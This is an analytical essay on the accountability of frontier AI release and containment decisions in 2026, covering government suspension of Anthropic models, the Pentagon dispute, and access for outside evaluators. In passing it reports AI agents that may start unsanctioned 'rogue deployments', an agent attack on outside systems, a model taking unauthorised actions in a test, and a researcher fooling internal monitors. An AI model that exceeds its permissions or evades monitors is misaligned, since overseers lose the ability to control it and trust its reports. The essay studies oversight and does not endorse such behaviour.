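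Disclosure can also produce the evidence needed to write better laws. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do, and that mandatory incident reports narrow this gap. Real incidents can help settle factual and political disagreements, and they prepare governments for future incidents. This argument is strongest when nobody yet knows what good practice looks like.

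I̶t̶ also fails if the law does not collect the evidence.

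## Has government intervention made the decisions more accountable?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government forced the company to withdraw it. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law; no state disclosure law gives officials that power. For 18 days, a cabinet secretary decided who could use Anthropic's strongest models.

### The order of 12 June

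Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required the company to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours.

Officials believed that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that holding every developer to this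 standard would essentially halt new releases.

The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates former White House adviser David Sacks's account that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass could make the model work as a cyber weapon. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold) identifies the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

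Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. Finding minor flaws in one body of code does not show what the technique would find in another. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials reversed their judgement within days, and the public has not seen the evidence that changed their minds.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organisations on a list attached to a second letter. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

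Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The last condition could matter long after the dispute over Fable 5, but it is unclear from the reported wording whether the government can delay a release or Anthropic only has to consult it.

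### A power borrowed from export law

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

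The published letter did not fully explain the decision. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but cut off access for foreign nationals of every country. Even a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa would have lost access. Lutnick also did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

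It is also uncertain whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. But Fable 5's customers receive only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, a risk Anthropic itself has warned about. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which probably would not have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

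No court ruled on the government's legal theory. Legion, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported, but dropped the case once access returned. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the government could use the same untested theory again.

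Congress was able to question the government about the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government made its own assessment of the risk, and named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the office responsible for such work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, however, reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, but that the results seem to have had little influence on a decision shaped by rival presidential advisers and business leaders. Publishing even a summary of the assessment would have helped to settle how much the testing influenced the decision.

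Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. When another member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal.

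### Picking OpenAI's customers

After OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models for federal agencies, the government asked it not to release them publicly. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

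Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and legally it probably was. But Anthropic's two best models had been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI could guess that the same might happen to its own models if it refused.

Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI also argued that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This was true, but only until a wider launch in July. The objection to choosing customers is weaker because OpenAI does the same through Trusted Access for Cyber, and officials, unlike OpenAI, have no product to sell. But early access can give one company an advantage over another, so officials who grant it will attract lobbying. A refused applicant would need to know which rule the government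 had applied and whether everyone else had faced the same one.

### CAISI and the unpublished framework

The government was already examining models before release by agreement with developers. In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can report its findings, but no developer or federal agency is legally required to act on them.

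CAISI's position weakened during the year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, became acting director in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

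That same month, the administration finished a review framework that President Trump had ordered in June. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August, but officials decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. Officials from several agencies then review those models.

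One reported term would improve on the state laws by restricting internal deployment. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use. But companies reportedly learned that they should submit models as close to launch as possible. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months before submitting it, and might never submit a model it does not plan to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

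The framework also appears to leave out models with freely downloadable weights, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, which their own models may have no way to get. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more federal oversight, argued that it belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it. Only the participants have read the rules, so neither critic can properly assess them.

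### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, 2026). The companies promised to evaluate their models internally, submit to independent outside audits and give their boards a role in oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The promise of outside audits goes further than California's law.

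The accord is voluntary, however, and no court can enforce it. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which could be expensive, as it had already been for Anthropic. But displeasure is a poor substitute for a sanction, because nobody can know in advance what will provoke it or how severe it will be.

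Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. The Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but none of those groups can reject its advice.

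By the end of November the new arrangements had produced few visible results. The most useful is probably the order to report security incidents immediately, which apparently came from the Force. The White House also commissioned a report on AI risks from its science advisers. Kornbluh notes that Trump's latest threat of agency action was to have the Securities and Exchange Commission require the technology to be called "Super Intelligence".

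CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and still belongs to the Commerce Department. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Trump's science and cybersecurity advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

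Supporters of the move say that working closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since its tests seem to have had little influence in June. But critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass it or the industry. Outsiders would be less likely to notice now that the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

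### Can officials use this discretion to punish a company?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of that worry, because it reached the courts. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency production powers to compel its services.

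The Pentagon had a serious democratic argument because voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to command the armed forces. Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over his department. Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, but it refused to drop the two limits because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and existing law was not adequate for AI surveillance. If the Pentagon found those limits unacceptable, it could have bought from another supplier.

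On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. According to the order, the government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, dated after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Officials had largely abandoned their claim that Anthropic could tamper with models the military was already using, and instead cited a lack of "trust", based on the company's dealings with the press.

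A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding by two votes to one a separate designation Hegseth had made under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the first law requires a risk of sabotage by "an adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon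 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but the California ruling against the wider punishment also stands. Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

The worry about retaliation is justified, since a court found that senior officials had punished a frontier developer for speaking. However, the evidence that the June export order was retaliation is much weaker than the evidence from February. Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But the White House then held back OpenAI's next release, and Lutnick restored Anthropic's access in under three weeks, which officials intent on ruining the company would be unlikely to do. Because the assessment is still secret, the government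 can't easily show that the order wasn't retaliation.

### Elected control and accountability

All of these interventions involved an elected president or people who work for him. That gives these officials a stronger democratic claim than any company board has. But an official can control a company without being accountable for how he does it. The table applies the four questions to each case.

| Intervention | Who decides? | Who must receive reasons? | Who can examine the facts? | Who can reverse the decision or punish? |
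|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | Anthropic received brief ones; Congress asked later | Government and Anthropic | Commerce Secretary; courts, though none ruled |
| GPT-5.6 request | White House officials, with OpenAI's consent | Nobody, under any published rule | Government and OpenAI | OpenAI could refuse, at some risk |
| CAISI testing agreements | The developer | Nobody | CAISI and the developer | The developer; CAISI cannot block a release |
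| August review framework | NSA director on coverage; the developer on taking part | Unknown | The reviewing officials | Unknown; export controls remain a threat |
| White House Accord | The companies | Nobody, under any enforceable rule | Outside auditors, if the companies hire them | Nobody in law |
| Pentagon designations | President and Defense Secretary | Anthropic and the courts | Judges, from the written record | The courts |

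The last column shows the biggest change for the companies. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, no outside body had used a legal power to overrule a developer's judgement about a release. By July it was clear that the Commerce Department could at least try to do so. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic now faced a forum that could impose consequences.

The officials face much less scrutiny. Kessler had to answer questions in public, which no law required of Anthropic in April, but he could decline to discuss Amazon's role and return to work under the same rules. Congress had passed the export law without providing for chatbots that a company runs on its own servers. Within two weeks, the government gave one of the two leading developers an order backed by criminal penalties and the other a request, and no published standard explains the difference.

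The Pentagon case does best on these questions, although it was the most abusive of the six. A judge compared the government's memorandum with what officials had said and done, and set the measures aside. This took six months and required a company that could afford two lawsuits, but the judge's 59 pages of reasons are public.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government's defence is strongest if it was right about Fable 5. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If a simple bypass turned the model into a hacking tool, each day it stayed online gave criminals and foreign agencies more time to use it. Making a public rule would have meant inviting comments and waiting months. Publishing the evidence might have revealed the bypass to more people. According to Sacks, officials had also tried asking first.

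Under those conditions, acting first and explaining later is reasonable. Officials may also have information about foreign intelligence services that companies and judges lack, and they cannot reveal it to justify a decision. For a related reason, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's ban. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

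Acting quickly can do harm. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But a government that waited for certainty would sometimes act too late, so it may have to accept a few mistaken shutdowns to stop a dangerous model in time.

This argument justifies a fast decision and a period of silence, but it is less convincing once the danger has passed. After 30 June, officials could have described the bypass in general terms and, if they had first approved the model, explained why. The August framework is even harder to defend as an emergency measure, because officials spent two months writing it and then briefed the companies it was supposed to restrain. The benchmarks may need to stay classified, as the June executive order allows, but naming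 the officials who run the review and telling a developer how to contest their findings would reveal very little of use to a foreign intelligence service.

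## Can outsiders check what the companies say?

Anthropic says that its online monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000 in August 2026. To confirm that figure, an outsider would need the monitor's records. To learn how much the monitor misses, they would have to test it from inside the company. Outsiders' ability to check containment therefore depends largely on the access the developer gives them.

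### Six kinds of access

Evaluators usually grade access by how much of a model they can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to retrain it on chosen data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

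That scale suits tests of what a model can do, but containment also depends on logs, permissions and people. The table therefore sorts access by what the outsider receives.

| What the outsider receives | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company promises, and whether the promise has changed | Whether staff keep it | Few, if the company removes sensitive details |
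| Ordinary use of a released model | Whether public safeguards stop a given request | What the model can do without them | Safety bypass; capability reconstruction |
| A model with safeguards off | What a thief or insider could get from it | How well the company guards that version | Weaponisation; credential compromise |
| Internal models | What the strongest models can do before any release | What permissions they have in daily use | Accidental exposure; model theft |
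| Internal records | What the monitors caught and how staff responded | Events that nobody logged, or records the company held back | Accidental exposure |
| A place on site | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Anything outside the agreed scope | Access persistence; credential compromise |

The risk categories in the last column come from Hurel and colleagues, but are applied here to a different list of access types. Capability reconstruction means rebuilding a model's abilities from what it reveals, and access persistence means permissions that outlast the evaluator's work. Google supported the project and developers took part in its workshops, so their work may give developers' worries extra weight. The worries are still realistic, because each login given to an outsider is another that a spy could steal.

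Guidelight had only public documents, so it could not tell whether a company had no containment plan or had one it kept private. Outsiders who test a model with its safeguards off learn more about the model but little more about the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models with some outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, but the exercise could not show either company how well the other controlled its internal agents.

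Developers also let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the British and American government institutes and to METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it hopes to do the embedded work it recommends, but the conclusion is supported by the fact that the attack began in a test inside OpenAI.

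METR and Redwood Research's review of that attack also shows how hard it is to work from a company's records. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called "significantly worse" than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Less careful investigators might have missed the gaps and written a confident report from incomplete records.

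### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR ran the broadest outside check of 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how the companies used AI internally from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were about to release a model. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

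Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR combined this information with its own tests and public evidence, and sorted the results into means, motive and opportunity.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. The published version opens with a redaction statement, which says that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

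METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher, posing as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they read a model's reasoning. METR inferred that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. Outsiders could not have learned either finding from Anthropic's documents. The reassuring finding depends on models reasoning openly, and the anonymous claims from November cast doubt on whether newer models do.

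METR discloses what it conceded to get this access. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn about the industry's controls in general but cannot tell which company's are weakest, though a regulator would probably want to know that most.

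METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies had appeared by the start of December. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so its findings from March are weak evidence about the models the companies were running by the end of the year.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government's institute has tested more models than most outside bodies. According to Hurel and colleagues, it assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, across several areas important to security. Its published work mostly covers what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but its tests can also reveal containment failures, as when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of them.

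Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need money from developers, and its staff can handle government secrets that a non-profit could not. But it is not a regulator. It gets models through agreements with developers, and no British law requires a company in San Francisco to provide one or to delay a release because of what the institute finds.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted these "embedded" evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it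 was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic settled its terms with METR, an outside evaluator, first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

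Other evaluators have less access or less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but its access and publication rights were still limited in October.

METR published its first assessment under the new terms on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

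The redactions in May had mattered much less, partly because METR had less access then. An evaluator who sees more confidential information can reach a better-informed conclusion but may be able to publish a smaller share of the reasons for it. Readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgment of the risk instead of Anthropic's.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce and the research lab Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire study how models behave and work internally.

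| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second study, of monitoring, not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
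| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI says it gives the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more access than outsiders normally get, but less than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

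The rules for talking to staff are particularly restrictive. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with any other employee. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This promise is useful, but an outsider would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken it.

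Employees may also be cautious because they fear dismissal. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that explanation. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators cannot easily measure what employees leave out because of fear.

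For containment, the topics assessors study may matter more than the access they get. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could find a flaw in how the company trains its models without asking why the staff on call in June let an evaluation continue after an alarm. Transluce hopes to study how test results affect release decisions in early 2027, which would come closer to such a check.

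By the start of December, the pledges had led to a substantial report on Anthropic and apparently none on OpenAI. Transluce's six weeks were just beginning and should end in mid-January, while Apollo's four months run until at least mid-March.

### Why the companies hold things back

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who works at one company and later at its rival could bring valuable ideas along without stealing any files.

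In October the companies and evaluators were discussing whether to ban evaluators from working inside two developers at once, and whether to have company staff observe them as they work. The ban seems reasonable, though it will strain a field with so few specialists. Observation is more damaging, because an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager to an evaluator while a colleague listens.

Ordinary security practices can deal with much of the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task needs, for a limited time, and making both sides responsible for security. Letting evaluators work on the developer's own machines, as both companies do, also means that less material is copied outside the company.

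Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately, such as a way around a model's safeguards that the company has not yet fixed. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software companies commonly ask the same of people who find flaws in their products. But the delay needs a deadline, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the fix.

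None of this helps when a fact is both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk. One answer is to show the full findings to fewer people. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This protects the secrets and gives the evidence to people who can act on it, but those people belong to the organisation under assessment. A public body with a legal duty of secrecy could read the same report without that conflict.

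### Who pays, who publishes and who must act

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture was a poor first choice, even if its staff are honest. Goodfire also looks more like a contractor than an auditor, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

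METR relies on donors, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer to grant it access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and said their decisions about drafting and redaction had been influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

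Companies are also free to carry on after a bad finding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the people affected about failed checks, and a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

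UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the legal requirements that can back such inspectors. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal regulations require a plant's operator to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. The regulations also bar staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

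| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The NRC, largely from compulsory fees on operators |
| Who can refuse or end access | Anthropic, as far as the law is concerned | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | The operator cannot |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results from internal-only models | The NRC, within secrecy laws |
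| Who must act on a bad finding | Nobody | Nobody, though the Safety and Security Committee can order a halt | The operator, if the NRC orders it |

The first row suggests that company money is not the main problem. Nuclear operators pay for most of their own regulation, but they can't withhold the fee from an inspector they dislike or hire a friendlier one. An AI developer can decline to renew an evaluator's access, and outsiders may not learn why.

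The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to giving AI evaluators a legal right of access. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code does not define "sufficient", and developers can choose not to sign.

Legal access would not guarantee good inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although NRC inspectors had been stationed there for years. Evaluators at AI companies also lack the detailed licence conditions that nuclear inspectors check a plant against. If Congress gave METR the same powers now, its staff could go anywhere in OpenAI's offices, but for most questions about containment they could enforce only the rules OpenAI had written.

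## Do these decisions need democratic authority?

The companies write most of the rules that an evaluator could hold them to. Whether they have any right to do so is a moral question, which Bovens's definition of accountability leaves open. The argument for giving the public the final say has four premises:

1. Decisions about containing frontier models impose serious risks on people who never consented to them.
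2. Those people cannot leave, and they cannot bargain for better terms.
3. Power of that kind needs authorisation from the people subject to it.
4. The companies do not have that authorisation.

If all four are true, the companies have no right to make these decisions alone. The first two hold up fairly well. The third requires too much as stated, and the fourth is only partly true.

### Who bears the risk?

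Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. Both seem to have suffered fairly little harm, so the claim that the risks are serious rests partly on harm that has not happened yet. But Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could threaten humanity's existence, so it has little reason to object when others take that risk seriously.

Some risk without consent is unavoidable. Every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, but most people think cars are worth the risk. Sam Altman seems to reason similarly about AI. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) quotes his belief that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right, but Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that trade for everyone else.

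The first premise fits some decisions better than others. Training a model that can break into computer systems and giving agents internet access both create risks, while withholding a finished model mostly reduces them. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, the organisations it left out had to wait to search their own systems with it, but they would probably have been worse off if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone.

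A customer who dislikes OpenAI's terms can leave for Google, but an Australian who had never opened a chatbot could do nothing to keep an OpenAI agent out of the Medicare statistics portal. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives two reasons why accepting a digital company's terms does little to justify its power. One person's agreement can impose burdens on others, on whose behalf that person has no right to agree, and agreement means little when refusing is not a reasonable option. Lazar was writing mainly about online platforms, but his first reason applies even more clearly to an escaped agent, whose victims may not use the company's products at all.

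The second premise is true of individuals and most organisations, but not of powerful governments, which can bargain with developers. The European Union negotiated access to Mythos, and the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business.

### Does being at risk give people a say?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers the most direct support for the third premise. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) defends the principle that a democracy should include everyone whose interests its decisions will probably affect. Goodin interprets this broadly, to cover "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". On his version, nearly everyone has a stake in nearly everything, so the natural result is one worldwide electorate that votes on everything, whereas a narrower version might require a different electorate for each decision. He thinks including people with no stake does no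 harm, because people who vote purely on their interests will vote at random when they have none.

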